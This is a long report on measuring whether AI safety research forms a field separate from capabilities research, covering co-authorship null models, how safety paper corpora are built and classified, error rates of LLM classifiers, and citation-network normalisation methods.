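# Measuring whether AI safety research is a separate field from AI capabilities research

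## What would make AI safety research a separate field

AI safety research is work meant to prevent harmful or unintended behaviour by AI systems. It includes alignment research, which is meant to make AI systems pursue what their designers or users intend, as well as work on resisting attacks, detecting misuse and reducing risks from the institutions around the technology. Capabilities research is meant to make AI systems better at tasks in general. The two have different aims but share companies, techniques and sometimes people, and researchers disagree about whether safety research is its own discipline or ordinary machine learning under another name.

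The standard disputed case is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on people's judgements of its outputs. Alignment researchers helped to develop it before it became part of commercial chatbots. The essay *What just happened?*, whose writer joined the AI company OpenAI in 2021, complains that through such work the distinction between alignment and capabilities research "lost most of its meaning". Leaders of the large laboratories have said something similar in their own defence. *Does progress in AI safety require progress in AI?* collects two such statements from 2023. Anthropic wrote that safety research has to happen on the most advanced models, and OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, called the separation of safety from capabilities a false dichotomy. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) takes the opposing view that conventional AI research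 practices break down when applied to alignment. The paper's pilot study found no independent verification in any of the papers examined, so separate standards are still mostly a proposal.

Anyone who funds or counts safety research has to decide what separates it from capabilities research. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) set up a grant programme for safety research in 2023, and its call for proposals, *Safe Learning-Enabled Systems*, stated that safety takes more than better accuracy and efficiency. *$20 million in NSF grants for safety research*, a post on a forum for alignment researchers, quotes a clause from the call that excludes proposals that raise safety mainly as a "downstream effect" of better performance on standard tasks. Reviewers who apply the clause must separate safety from capabilities in each proposal. NSF later announced $10.9 million in awards.

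*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 34 safety papers accepted at AI conferences in 2020 (0.5% of all accepted papers) and 1,282 in 2025 (6.4%). That growth means much less if many of the new papers would have appeared anyway as ordinary work on reliability or reasoning. A similar problem arises with computing power. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026) models a company that allocates 50% of its compute to capability research, 5% to safety research and 45% to customers, and it assumes that compute used for safety does not advance the frontier. If much safety work does advance it, the 5% overstates what the company gives up by doing safety research.

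### What sociologists mean by a field

There is no official test for whether a research area is a separate field. In *Bibliometric Delineation of Scientific Fields*, a handbook chapter on how to collect the literature of a research area, Zitt, Lelu and colleagues (2019) write that there is "no ground truth" for defining scientific domains. They contrast disciplines, which have university posts, careers and formal evaluation, with "invisible colleges", looser groups of people who exchange work informally. Publication records show invisible colleges fairly well but capture only part of what makes a discipline, because evidence of teaching, funding and personal ties is mostly found elsewhere.

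A field usually has shared problems and a shared literature, a community that trains newcomers and cites its own members, and a boundary that members defend. The historian of physics Peter Galison writes in *Trading Zone* that theorists, experimenters and instrument makers in twentieth-century physics had their own journals, conferences and circuits for exchanging preprints, and that many universities admitted graduate students to a specific group. AI safety does poorly on the conference criterion, since most of the safety papers counted in *Whose Safety?* appeared at four machine learning venues rather than at separate safety meetings. But conference records leave out forum posts and unpublished preprints, where a good deal of safety research circulates.

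Galison argues that separate communities can work together closely without merging. Anthropologists have described peoples who trade even though they disagree about what the goods mean, and Galison uses the term "trading zone" for the place where scientific groups coordinate in this way. RLHF could be one of the goods traded between safety and capabilities research, since an alignment researcher may value it as a way to give a model human goals, and a product team as a way to make an assistant more useful. Contact between safety and capabilities researchers therefore does not prove that they are one community.

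Boundaries also benefit the people who draw them. Gieryn (1983), in *Boundary-Work and the Demarcation of Science from Non-Science*, studied how scientists publicly describe their work to distinguish it from rivals. The Victorian physicist John Tyndall stressed science's useful facts when contrasting it with religion, and its abstract theory when contrasting it with engineering. Gieryn called this boundary-work and found three goals behind it: to expand into territory that others claim, to monopolise authority and resources, and to protect a profession from outside control. Gieryn added that boundary-work is no doubt useful to specialties within science too.

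One of Gieryn's cases closely resembles this dispute. In 1982 a panel of the US National Academy of Sciences separated basic research from technology when it argued against government limits on publication, but stressed how much technology owes to basic research when it discussed public support. An AI company can likewise present safety as distinct from capabilities when it reports its commitments, and as inseparable from them when it explains why it trains ever larger models. Gieryn warns against reading bad faith into such shifts, because both descriptions can be true. The label "safety" on a paper is therefore evidence of where its authors want the boundary, but only weak evidence of what the paper does.

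### Three questions that people run together

AI safety research could be separate from capabilities research in at least three senses. Its literature is separate if safety papers build on different work and discuss different topics than capabilities papers do. Its researchers are separate if they write mainly with one another and stay in safety. Its effects are separate if work that makes a system safer leaves the system's general ability roughly unchanged.

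Safety research can be separate from capabilities research in its literature and people but not in its results. A group of thirty researchers might work on making language models truthful, publish only with each other and cite mostly each other. They would be a closed field by any measure of literature or people. But Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, divide truthfulness into accuracy, calibration (confidence that matches how often the model is right) and honesty. If the group's gains come from accuracy, its main product is a more capable model. Conversely, a computer vision group with no ties to the safety community might improve anomaly detection, the ability to notice inputs unlike the training data. Hendrycks and Mazeika show that such progress is possible with little gain in general capability.

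Judged by its effects, safety research can fail to be separate from capabilities research in more than one way. Safety and capability can rise together, which worries Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024). In *Safetywashing*, they want to define safety research as goals that are empirically separable from general capabilities. One can also improve at the expense of the other. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) uses the common term "safety tax" for the loss of general ability, and the added engineering, that a safety method can bring. For AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools, *Beyond the Leaderboard* (2026) describes the two kinds of improvement as only partially correlated, since training aimed at safe behaviour cut vulnerability by more than general progress would predict.

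The table sets out what one would expect to find at either extreme.

| Evidence | If safety research is separate | If it is capabilities research under another name |
|---|---|---|
| Citations | Safety papers cite each other far more than chance would give, and their reference lists share little with those of capabilities papers | Safety papers cite capabilities papers as readily as they cite each other |
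| Authors | Safety researchers mostly write with safety researchers, and few people move across | The same teams write both kinds of paper, and people move freely |
| Texts | An algorithm that sorts papers by their words alone puts safety papers into themes of their own | Safety papers scatter across the ordinary themes of machine learning |
| Benchmark scores | A model's general ability gives little clue to its safety scores | The most capable models also get the best safety scores |

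Citations and texts are evidence about whether the literature is separate, authorship about whether the people are, and benchmark scores about whether the effects are. Benchmark scores measure effects less directly than they seem to. Because they compare finished models, they can show that a supposed safety property rises with general ability, but not whether a given safety paper caused any of the rise. Finding that out requires tracing the paper's result into later systems.

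### Networks, labels and null models

Several of these tests use networks, which consist of nodes and the links between them. The nodes may be researchers, linked if they have written a paper together, or papers, linked if one cites the other. A node's degree is its number of links. Each node also has a group label, such as "safety" or "capabilities", and the obvious measure is the share of links that join two nodes with the same label.

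The share of links that stay within a group can be very misleading on its own. Suppose 80 of a network's 100 coauthorship links stay within a group. Each link has two ends, and if each group holds half of the 200 ends, random pairing would put 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.50 of the links within a group, so 80 is far more than expected by chance. If safety researchers hold only 10% of the ends, random pairing would put 0.1² + 0.9² = 0.82 of the links within a group, so 80 is slightly fewer than expected. In this second case, the 20 links between the groups use up all 20 of the safety researchers' ends, so no safety researcher in the network has written with another, even though 80% of the links are within a group.

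Newman, in *Mixing patterns in networks*, calls the tendency of like to link with like assortative mixing and proposes measures that correct for this. For group labels the correction is

(observed share − expected share) / (1 − expected share),

which gives 0.60 in the first network and −0.11 in the second. A value of 1 means that no link crosses the boundary, and 0 means that the labels make no difference. The correction matters a great deal here, because safety is small next to the rest of AI research. If safety researchers held 6.4% of link ends, the same share that safety papers had of accepted papers in 2025, chance alone would place about 88% of links within a group.

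Real networks are more uneven than this arithmetic assumes, so researchers usually estimate the chance expectation by computer. They build many randomised versions of the data, called null models, take the same measurement on each, and see how often the result matches the real value. One common method, a label shuffle, keeps every link in place and reassigns the tags at random. The other, degree-preserving rewiring, keeps the tags and changes the links. It replaces two links, A–B and C–D, with A–D and C–B, and repeats this many times with other pairs. Each member of the network keeps the same number of links but has different partners.

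In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) applied both null models to a co-authorship network of AI safety researchers and AI ethics researchers, who study fairness, accountability and present social harms. They found that 83.1% of co-authorship links were between researchers in the same group. In 1,000 runs of each null model, fewer than 1% of the random networks had a share that high.

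The features a null model holds fixed determine which explanations it can rule out. The simplest kind keeps only the number of links. The configuration model, the family that includes degree-preserving rewiring, also keeps every node's degree and randomises the rest, as *Scaling laws in empirical networks* (2026) explains. Keeping degrees fixed guards against mistaking a few very prolific authors for a division between groups. *Configuring Random Graph Models with Fixed Degree Sequences* (2016) shows that the choice among variants of the configuration model is harmless when two nodes can share at most one link, but can change results when they can share several, as two people who write several papers together do.

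Neither the shuffle nor the rewiring accounts for a problem specific to co-authorship. A paper with ten authors creates 45 links. If researchers' tags come from the papers they wrote, as in Roytburg and Miller's study, those ten people will tend to share a tag. When they do, the paper adds 45 within-group links that are weak evidence of whom anyone chose to work with. Both methods break up the group of ten, so part of the surplus of within-group links over chance comes from how papers become links. Roytburg and Miller dropped authors with only one paper, which should reduce the effect without removing it. A stricter null model would reshuffle who wrote which paper and then rebuild both links and tags.

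### Separate from what, and by how much

The 83.1% figure compares safety with ethics, so it doesn't measure the distance between safety and capabilities. Safety researchers could be far from ethicists because they are so close to mainstream machine learning.

Comparing the vocabulary of safety research with that of another field can easily mislead, depending on which field is chosen. *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides* (2026) lists methods that appeared in its collection of safety papers but not in its ethics papers. Some look like safety specialities, such as monitoring a model's written reasoning or using sparse autoencoders to analyse what happens inside a network. But the list also includes continual learning and self-supervised learning, which are standard topics in machine learning. Hendrycks and Mazeika give self-supervised learning as an example of capabilities work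 that happens to help safety. These last two terms distinguish safety papers from ethics papers, but they would probably make safety research look similar to capabilities research.

None of these tests will give a plain yes or no. Every specialty cites itself more than chance would predict, so exceeding a null model is weak evidence of a separate field. A more useful comparison is with an undisputed part of machine learning, such as computer vision or speech recognition. If safety papers were no more self-contained than vision papers, safety research would be better described as an ordinary specialty than as a separate field.

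Whether a field is separate can also change within a few years. *Mapping change in scientific specialties* (1996) used citations between journals from 1982 to 1992 to test whether AI had become a discipline, and found no set of journals with the character of a discipline until 1988. That set did not include neural network research, on which nearly all of today's AI is based.

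## Deciding which papers count as safety research

Citation counts, co-authorship networks and text comparisons all start from a list of safety papers, and careful people draw up very different lists. *Whose Safety?* reclassified 1,882 conference papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as safety research. It kept only 27.3% as safety and moved 31.0% to a separate class for reliability and explainability, 32.1% to general machine learning and 9.6% to ethics. By contrast, 81.1% of the papers that Roytburg and Miller had labelled as ethics kept that label.

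The two studies disagree mainly because they define safety differently. Roytburg and Miller follow a broad tradition that counts robustness, uncertainty estimation and verification as safety research. *Whose Safety?* limits the term to work on highly capable systems and the risks of misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophe. The broad definition includes papers on topics such as making image classifiers robust to noise, which probably cite ordinary computer vision research and so make safety look like part of machine learning. Under the narrow definition, most of these papers move to the comparison group, and safety looks more distinct.

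### Six ways to build a corpus

The simplest method is to search a database for characteristic phrases. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) wrote queries for eleven areas, from value alignment to privacy, and adjusted them until about 90% of sampled results were relevant. That figure doesn't measure how many relevant papers the queries missed. They dropped verifiability because no query for it returned clean results. Their corpus also looks unlike today's safety research. The journal with the most technical safety articles was *Expert Systems with Applications*, and 929 articles had the keyword "fuzzy systems", an older technique that rarely comes up in alignment research.

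Keyword searches can match papers that use the same words in other senses. "Alignment" can mean lining up two medical images, and "bias" can be a purely statistical term. Roytburg and Miller's 114 safety keywords include "testing", "validation" and "human feedback", the last of which matches papers on making a chatbot more useful as well as papers on making it safer. In a trial on 225 hand-labelled papers, their keywords matched 90.67% of the safety papers, with a false positive rate of 41.3%. The 90.67% is probably too high, because the safety papers in the trial came from the same surveys as the keywords. Roytburg and Miller then had a language model check every matching paper, which removed many false positives but could not recover safety papers that the keywords had missed.

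Picking papers by hand avoids most of these mistakes, and one study of co-authorship uses a canon of 200 papers. But a canon is limited to what its compilers already know, so it favours well-known work by established groups and leaves out borderline papers, which are the most likely to connect safety with the rest of machine learning. Literature reviews have a similar problem, because each reflects its writers' interests. Safe reinforcement learning is prominent in the papers that *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025) selected, with "robust", "control", "agent" and "explore" among the most distinctive terms. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026), a survey with a coded pool of 683 papers, warns that its counts do not estimate how common anything is in the field.

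A corpus can also grow from a few seed papers, by adding the works they cite, the works that cite them, or other papers by the same people. This finds relevant papers whatever words they use, but it misses isolated work and picks up papers from neighbouring subjects. It is also poorly suited to testing whether safety researchers form a closed network, because it selects papers for being connected. Roytburg and Miller left preprints out partly because they could not search all of them without following network links, which would have distorted the result.

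Another shortcut is to count every paper from a list of safety organisations as safety research. This includes their other papers, which for a large AI company may be mostly capabilities research. It also misses safety research done elsewhere. In the conference data described next, only about 600 of roughly 2,300 safety papers had a verified link to a known safety organisation or funder, so this method would have missed nearly three quarters of them.

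The two remaining methods classify each paper by its content. A trained classifier learns from examples that people have labelled, while a general-purpose language model reads each title and abstract and applies a written definition. Both can handle millions of words and take context into account better than a keyword search. They include papers whose abstracts mention safety prominently, but miss papers whose safety relevance appears only in the body.

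### The conference tracker of 2026

*How much of ML research is about AI safety*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong with a searchable website, used a language model to count safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. It is the largest such count so far, covering all 55,794 papers accepted at the main tracks of the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) and the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) from 2019 to 2026, and Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS) from 2019 to 2025. The model, DeepSeek V4 Flash, sorted each paper into one of four classes based on its title and abstract: AI safety; truthfulness, reliability and explainability; ethics and fairness; or general capabilities. It labelled 2,328 papers, or 4.2%, as safety.

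| Year | Safety share | Labelled safety | All accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 0.3% | 9 | 2,701 |
| 2020 | 0.7% | 26 | 3,669 |
| 2021 | 0.7% | 31 | 4,674 |
| 2022 | 1.0% | 48 | 4,998 |
| 2023 | 1.5% | 101 | 6,619 |
| 2024 | 4.2% | 370 | 8,905 |
| 2025 | 6.1% | 744 | 12,249 |
| 2026 (ICLR and ICML only) | 8.3% | 999 | 11,979 |

The share grew about 25-fold in seven years, though from a base of nine papers. The missing 2026 NeurIPS papers should not affect the share much, because the three conferences have had similar proportions of safety work.

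The model also assigned each safety paper to one of 17 subdomains and scored how central safety was to the paper. Interpretability, which studies what happens inside a model, is the largest subdomain with 657 papers. Alignment training follows with 457, adversarial robustness (resistance to inputs designed to cause errors) with 298 and red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave) with 286. These four make up 73% of the total. Adversarial robustness was the largest area from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. The tracker has few papers on some topics that feature heavily in public discussion of AI risk, with 34 on scheming and deception, nine on control (keeping a model safe even if it is working against its developers) and three on biological risk.

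A conference corpus therefore represents the parts of safety research that are closest to ordinary machine learning. The tracker's post says its data show how safety integrates into wider AI research, but do not cover the whole safety field, because workshop papers, preprints, reports and blog posts are missing. The post also acknowledges that the line between safety and neighbouring classes is fuzzy, and that the tracker does not score how much a paper bears on catastrophic risk, because language models judged this poorly and even human judgements could conflict. The post gives no error rate for the classification, but it makes the rubric and the model's reasoning for each paper public.

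*Whose Safety?* found a very similar trend at ten venues, with safety at 6.4% of accepted papers in 2025, compared with the tracker's 6.1%. This agreement is only limited confirmation because both projects used DeepSeek models, sorted papers into nearly the same four classes, and covered mostly the same papers. If DeepSeek models tend to misclassify a certain kind of abstract, both counts will contain the same mistake.

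The tracker assigns each paper exactly one class, which is its most serious limitation for judging whether the fields are separate. An RLHF paper might report that the model became both less harmful and better at following instructions. It contributes to both safety and capabilities, but the tracker must file it under one. The measured overlap between safety and general capabilities is therefore zero by design, even if every safety paper also improved general performance. The score for how central safety is to a paper does not fix this, because only papers already in the safety class receive it.

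Measuring overlap would require judging separately whether each paper aims to reduce harm and whether it aims to improve general ability, so that a paper could score high on both. *Whose Safety?* takes a small step toward this by recording whether safety is a paper's primary goal or one of two equal goals. But it reports the two groups together, and when a paper has two equal goals, the other one may not be capability.

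### A broader definition gives a different count

The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO), a data project at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, counts safety research across the whole scientific literature. ETO first estimated that there were about 30,000 safety articles from 2017 to 2022, or 2% of all AI research, in *The state of global AI safety research*. An update, *Still a drop in the bucket*, estimated about 45,000 for 2018 to 2023, still about 2%.

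ETO has since updated its data to cover 2019–2024. Its *AI safety* page lists 11,829 safety articles with an American author, 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 safety articles overall. Safety's share of AI research may also have risen. According to ETO's *Announcing Updates to the Research Almanac*, nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine made up roughly 10% of English-language AI research in the same years. That implies about two million AI articles in total, of which safety would be a little under 3%.

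These figures use a much broader definition of safety than the tracker does. ETO's *How we define AI safety tools* describes safety research as work that helps AI systems do what they are meant to do in the real world with few harmful side effects. The definition covers robustness, explainability, undesired bias and ways to implement specific ideas of fairness. It leaves out most work on privacy, general improvements in accuracy or efficiency, and research agendas. The last exclusion might well rule out *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, a 2016 paper that Roytburg and Miller credit with defining the field's technical agenda.

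ETO's broader definition gives a lower share of safety papers (2%) than the tracker's narrower one (4.2%), mostly because they cover different years. Papers from 2024 onwards dominate the tracker's total, and ETO's first two estimates do not cover those years. From 2019 to 2022, the tracker labelled 114 of 16,042 papers as safety, or 0.7%. ETO's 2% for 2017 to 2022 is nearly three times as high.

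Counting fairness papers as safety research could alone explain a gap of that size. *Whose Safety?* found 34 safety papers and 318 ethics papers among 6,946 papers from 2020. About 40% of ethics papers each year concerned fairness, which would be around 127 in 2020. Moving them into the safety class would raise safety's share from 0.5% to about 2.3%. The relative effect is smaller over 2020 to 2025 because safety in the narrow sense grew quickly. Adding 1,778 fairness papers to the 2,182 safety papers from those years raises the share from 3.1% to 5.7%.

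Counting explainability and robustness papers as safety research would raise the figure further. *Whose Safety?* reclassified Roytburg and Miller's safety papers and put more of them in the reliability and explainability class than in the safety class. If both classes counted as safety, the share of papers that kept the safety label would rise from 27.3% to 58.3%.

This arithmetic is only a rough guide to the gap between ETO and the tracker. ETO does not count every fairness paper as safety research, and three of the ten venues in *Whose Safety?* are ethics conferences, which inflates the number of fairness papers. ETO also divides by all English-language AI articles, including a large applied literature in medicine and engineering, while the tracker divides by papers at three selective conferences. If safety work is rarer in the applied literature, including that literature lowers ETO's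 safety share and hides part of the effect of its wider definition.

The definition also affects how fast the field appears to grow. ETO's count rose by 312%, or about fourfold, between 2018 and 2023, while the tracker's annual count rose elevenfold between 2019 and 2023. Research on fairness and explainability was already well established, so including it makes safety research look larger and older, with steadier growth.

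The rules for what counts as safety research can also make the field appear to grow. *Whose Safety?* counts attacks on language models as safety research but attacks on image classifiers as reliability research. As researchers moved from image classifiers to language models, some of the same kind of work began to count as safety research, even if their aims stayed the same.

### How small errors spoil a rare category

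Safety papers are a small part of AI research, so a classifier can label most papers correctly and still produce a poor list of safety papers. Its errors can be measured by its sensitivity (also called recall), which is the share of safety papers it finds, and its specificity, which is the share of other papers it rejects.

Suppose that 4% of 10,000 papers are safety papers, and that a classifier has 90% sensitivity and 97% specificity. It finds 360 of the 400 safety papers, but it also wrongly accepts 3% of the 9,600 other papers, which is 288. Only 360 of the 648 papers it selects are safety papers, so its precision is about 56%.

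Precision also depends on how common safety papers are. The same classifier would have a precision of about 8% in a year when 0.3% of papers were safety papers, and about 73% in a year when 8.3% were. It would also greatly understate the growth between those years, because the share of papers it selected would triple, from 3.3% to 10.2%, while the true share rose almost 28-fold.

If the two error rates are known, the overall share is easy to correct:

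true share = (selected share + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

In the first example this is (0.0648 + 0.97 − 1) / (0.90 + 0.97 − 1), which gives back 0.04. But the formula does not identify which 288 papers were wrongly selected, so it can correct a count but not a citation network. If those papers are ordinary machine learning papers, their citations and co-authors will make safety research seem better connected to capabilities research than it is.

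The tracker must have a lower false positive rate than this hypothetical classifier, at least for the early years. It labelled only 0.3% of the 2019 papers as safety, so it cannot have mislabelled more than about 0.3% of the non-safety papers. At that rate, at most about 40 of the 999 papers labelled as safety in 2026 would be false positives. The rate may well have risen, though, because far more papers now study language models and mention alignment or harmful outputs in passing, and the tracker could mistake these for safety research.

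According to ETO's *Documentation*, staff read the titles and abstracts of 2,806 articles and marked each one as safety or not. They then wrote 83 simple rules, most of them based on keywords, publication venues or dates. A program combined the rules' results into rough labels for a larger set of articles, and ETO trained a statistical model on those labels. When tested on articles kept aside for checking, 73.1% of those the model marked as safety were safety articles (precision), and the model found 79.8% of the safety articles among them (sensitivity).

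Those figures may not hold for the AI literature as a whole. Combined with ETO's reported overall accuracy, they imply that about 30% of the checked articles were safety articles and that the model wrongly accepted about 13% of the rest. Its false positive rate across all AI research must be lower, because it selects only about 2% of articles. ETO drew many of the articles for labelling from safety-related venues, so they probably included unusually many that resemble safety research but aren't. The precision of the 45,000-article estimate is therefore unknown. ETO calls its figures estimates and says that the model produces false positives.

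Human judgement limits how well a classifier can identify safety research. When other researchers at the centre independently labelled 256 of ETO's articles, they agreed with the first label 75% of the time. A classifier trained on such labels also learns their uncertainty, and if two informed readers disagree about a paper, no one can say the classifier is wrong about it.

*Whose Safety?* checked its labels against those of a second language model from a different family. At the first screening, the two models agreed on 98% of papers about whether to keep them as safety or ethics. They agreed on 85% about whether the concern was central enough for the paper to stay. Most papers pass this second test, so the models would often agree by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, was only 0.46 on the second test, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

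One of the study's two writers then read the papers on which the models disagreed. The writer agreed with the second model on 18 of the 30 disagreements at the first screening. In all 18, the study had wrongly kept a paper, an error the second stage is meant to correct. But this check cannot find papers that both models misclassified in the same way, and it is not fully independent because it relies on one writer's reading of the study's own definitions.

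### Finding what the selection put there

The way papers are selected can also make safety research look like a separate field when it isn't. Suppose a researcher collects all papers whose abstracts contain "jailbreak", "red teaming" or "scalable oversight", calls them safety papers, and compares their words with those of other papers. The safety papers will have a distinctive vocabulary even if safety and capabilities researchers work on identical problems, because the researcher picked the papers for their vocabulary.

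After filtering, Roytburg and Miller scored each paper by dividing its number of safety keyword matches by its total number of safety and ethics matches. A paper with only safety matches counted as pure safety. This is a workable way to sort papers before studying who wrote them, since co-authorship is separate evidence from keywords. But the labels can't be used to show that safety and ethics papers use different words, because they were assigned based on those words.

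Having a language model classify papers by their abstracts reduces the problem but doesn't solve it. The model takes account of meaning, but its labels still depend on how authors present their work. Two teams might use the same method to make an AI system follow instructions, with one writing about "alignment" and the other about "helpfulness". If the model labels the first paper safety and the second capabilities, a text comparison will find a boundary between the fields that comes mainly from the wording of the abstracts.

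The definition of safety research can affect whether it looks like a separate field. Under ETO's guidelines, general gains in accuracy don't count as safety research, and articles that stress benchmark performance are less likely to qualify. *Whose Safety?* puts generic reliability gains in a separate class, partly in response to Ren and colleagues' argument that such gains can be mistaken for safety progress. Both rules are sensible for keeping capabilities work out of a count of safety research, but they also remove many of the papers in which safety and capabilities overlap. Finding that the remaining papers rarely report capability gains would therefore be very weak evidence that the fields are separate.

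*Whose Safety?* has the same problem in its main subject, how AI research treats racial harm. Its rules usually classify work on social bias as ethics, so it acknowledges that finding race research in that class is "partly true by construction". It therefore also uses evidence that does not depend on the classification, including the words each abstract uses for the harm and where each paper was published.

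To test whether safety and capabilities are separate fields, researchers can select papers by one feature and compare them by another. Papers selected by their words are better suited to comparing citations or co-authors, while papers selected by organisation are better suited to comparing words. If the only available corpus was selected by keywords, researchers can delete those keywords before comparing the texts, though related words will remain and preserve some of the same differences. Repeating the analysis with a narrow and a broad definition of safety research takes little extra work, and a result that holds under both is much harder to dismiss.

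### What no corpus contains

All these methods select only from public papers. According to ETO's documentation, commercial and military research may never appear in open sources, and there is no way to know how much of it exists. Stanford HAI's annual *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found that industry now produces over 90% of notable AI models, and that developers increasingly withhold training code, dataset sizes and parameter counts.

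This gap could bias the results in either direction. Safety and capabilities staff at a company may share code and run experiments on the same models without ever writing a paper together, so publication records would make them look more separate than they are. A company may also publish its safety work but keep its capabilities work secret. Its safety papers would then have to cite whatever capabilities research is public, and the links between the two inside the company would not show up.

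Juric and colleagues noted in 2020 that the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the oldest groups working on alignment, had decided not to publish most of its research for security reasons. They also observed that a considerable amount of interesting safety research appeared only on preprint servers, in blog posts or in blog comments.

Forum posts complicate the comparison between fields because safety researchers seem to use them far more than most machine learning researchers do. Leaving them out removes what is probably the most inward-looking part of the safety literature. If they are included, as Kirchner and colleagues did in a dataset of alignment research, informal posts are compared with formal papers, and some of the difference will come from genre.

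Preprints fill part of the gap, and some tools already depend on them. *The Guardrail*, a free website, uses automatic relevance scoring to pick out safety papers from the preprint server arXiv, and its creator acknowledges both false positives and false negatives. The supply of preprints also depends on arXiv's rules. In October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two new papers a month. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) describes the cap as a stopgap while arXiv works out how to handle papers written with AI tools. Submissions had nearly doubled, from 20,569 in September 2024 to 40,363 in September 2026. In arXiv's AI category they had grown more than sixfold, according to Avasthi (2026), who criticised the cap and noted that rejected submissions also count towards it.

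The cap did not immediately reduce the total number of new papers. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reported about 42,000 in October. The cap may still change who appears in the record. It applies only to the person who submits a paper, so members of a large collaboration can take turns submitting, as telescoper (2026) noted on an astronomy blog. A researcher who works alone does not have this option. Monthly counts of safety preprints through October 2026 could therefore shift even if the research itself does not.

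The Decoder reported that arXiv's computer science section now expects review articles and position papers to have passed peer review elsewhere. Ordinary research papers are exempt, including those on the social effects of technology. Review articles and position papers tend to define a field, identify the work that belongs to it, and cite widely across it. If fewer of them reach arXiv, a citation network built from preprints will lose some of the papers that connect its parts.

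## Citation networks

References show which earlier work researchers build on, so looking at what safety papers cite, and which papers cite them, can help test whether safety has its own literature. The techniques date from the 1960s and 1970s, and researchers have since used them to map all of science. No published study seems to have compared safety papers with capabilities papers this way. The closest study, from Georgetown's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), mapped only safety research and found several separate clusters instead of one field. That result depends heavily on choices that researchers have to make in any citation map.

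### Three kinds of link

Direct citation links two papers when one cites the other. Bibliographic coupling links two papers when their reference lists share an item, and the link is stronger when they share more items. Co-citation links two papers when a third paper cites both, and its strength is the number of papers that do so. Kessler proposed bibliographic coupling in 1963 to show the structure of physics. *Co-citation in the scientific literature* (Small, 1973) introduced co-citation with an example from particle physics, and Irina Marshakova independently published the same idea that year.

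Citations can link a paper on detecting deception in language models to one on improving their reasoning in three ways. If the deception paper cites the reasoning paper, its authors knew the work and may have used it. The two papers are coupled if they cite the same earlier papers, even if neither team has heard of the other. They are co-cited if a later paper cites both, and its authors may see them as related even if the original teams did not. Safety research could well look close to capabilities research by coupling and distant by co-citation, because almost everyone who studies language models cites the same few papers on how to train them.

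Small compared direct citation, co-citation and bibliographic coupling on ten physics papers. Klavans and Boyack reanalysed the data in *Which type of citation analysis generates the most accurate taxonomy* (2015) and found a correlation of 0.50 between co-citation and direct citation, and 0.16 between coupling and direct citation. Ten papers is a tiny sample, but it is enough to show that a study can't swap one kind of link for another and expect the same map.

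A paper's reference list is fixed at publication, so bibliographic coupling between two papers can be measured as soon as both are published, and it never changes. Co-citation builds up over years and changes with researchers' interests. *A comparison of citation-based clustering and topic modeling for science mapping* (2023) points out that co-citation leaves out recent papers that nobody has cited yet. This is a serious drawback for safety research, since over 40% of the safety papers in the conference tracker came out in 2026.

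Early mappers of science chose co-citation partly because their computing power was limited. Klavans and Boyack estimate that a direct-citation map of a single year's literature in the early 1970s would have required clustering nearly 400,000 papers, which was not feasible then. The first direct-citation map of all science came only in 2012 and covered about ten million publications.

Klavans and Boyack tested which kind of citation link is most accurate by using papers with at least 100 references. Such a paper usually covers one topic thoroughly, so a good map should place most of its references in a few clusters. Direct citation did this better than bibliographic coupling or co-citation. But it works best on large collections that span many years, and *Granularity of algorithmically constructed publication-level classifications of research publications* (2018) notes that coupling may be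 preferable for small or medium ones. For safety papers from the last two years, coupling is probably the better choice.

### From reference lists to a map

Making a map takes four steps: count the links, normalise the counts, group the papers into clusters, and label the clusters.

Raw counts must be normalised because they are higher for popular papers. *A Comparison of Two Techniques for Bibliometric Mapping* (van Eck, Waltman and colleagues, 2010) gives the example of two journals that publish very similar articles, but one publishes ten times as many. The larger journal will have about ten times as many co-citations with any third journal, although its subject is no closer to that of the third journal.

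Let c_ij be the number of papers that cite both i and j, and let s_i be the number that cite i. Two common ways to normalise are

cosine = c_ij / √(s_i × s_j)

association strength = c_ij / (s_i × s_j)

Measures of co-citation can disagree about which of two papers is closer to a third. In an invented example, 40 papers cite an RLHF paper. Eight of them also cite a safety paper, which has 10 citations in all, and 30 also cite a capabilities paper, which has 90. The capabilities paper is closer to the RLHF paper by the number of shared citations, but the safety paper is closer by the share of its own citations that are shared, at 80% compared with 33%.

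| Measure | RLHF paper and safety paper | RLHF paper and capabilities paper |
|---|---|---|
| Co-citations | 8 | 30 |
| Cosine | 8 / √(40 × 10) = 0.40 | 30 / √(40 × 90) = 0.50 |
| Association strength | 8 / (40 × 10) = 0.020 | 30 / (40 × 90) = 0.008 |

By cosine, the RLHF paper belongs nearer the capabilities paper. By association strength, it belongs nearer the safety paper, and by a wide margin.

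The two measures disagree because only association strength accounts for the overlap expected by chance. It is proportional to the number of co-citations divided by the number that chance would produce. If the corpus contains 1,000 citing papers, chance would give the RLHF paper 40 × 10 / 1,000 = 0.4 co-citations with the safety paper and 3.6 with the capabilities paper. The actual counts are 20 times and about 8 times as high, respectively. Cosine measures only how much the two sets of citing papers overlap.

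van Eck and Waltman (2009), in *How to Normalize Co-Occurrence Data?*, argue that association strength is the right choice because it properly corrects for size, and that cosine, despite its popularity, does not. They also examine two other common measures. In the RLHF example, the Jaccard index, which divides co-citations by the number of papers that cite either work, agrees with cosine (0.30 for the capabilities paper against 0.19). The inclusion index, which divides by the smaller of the two citation counts, narrowly favours the safety paper (0.80 against 0.75).

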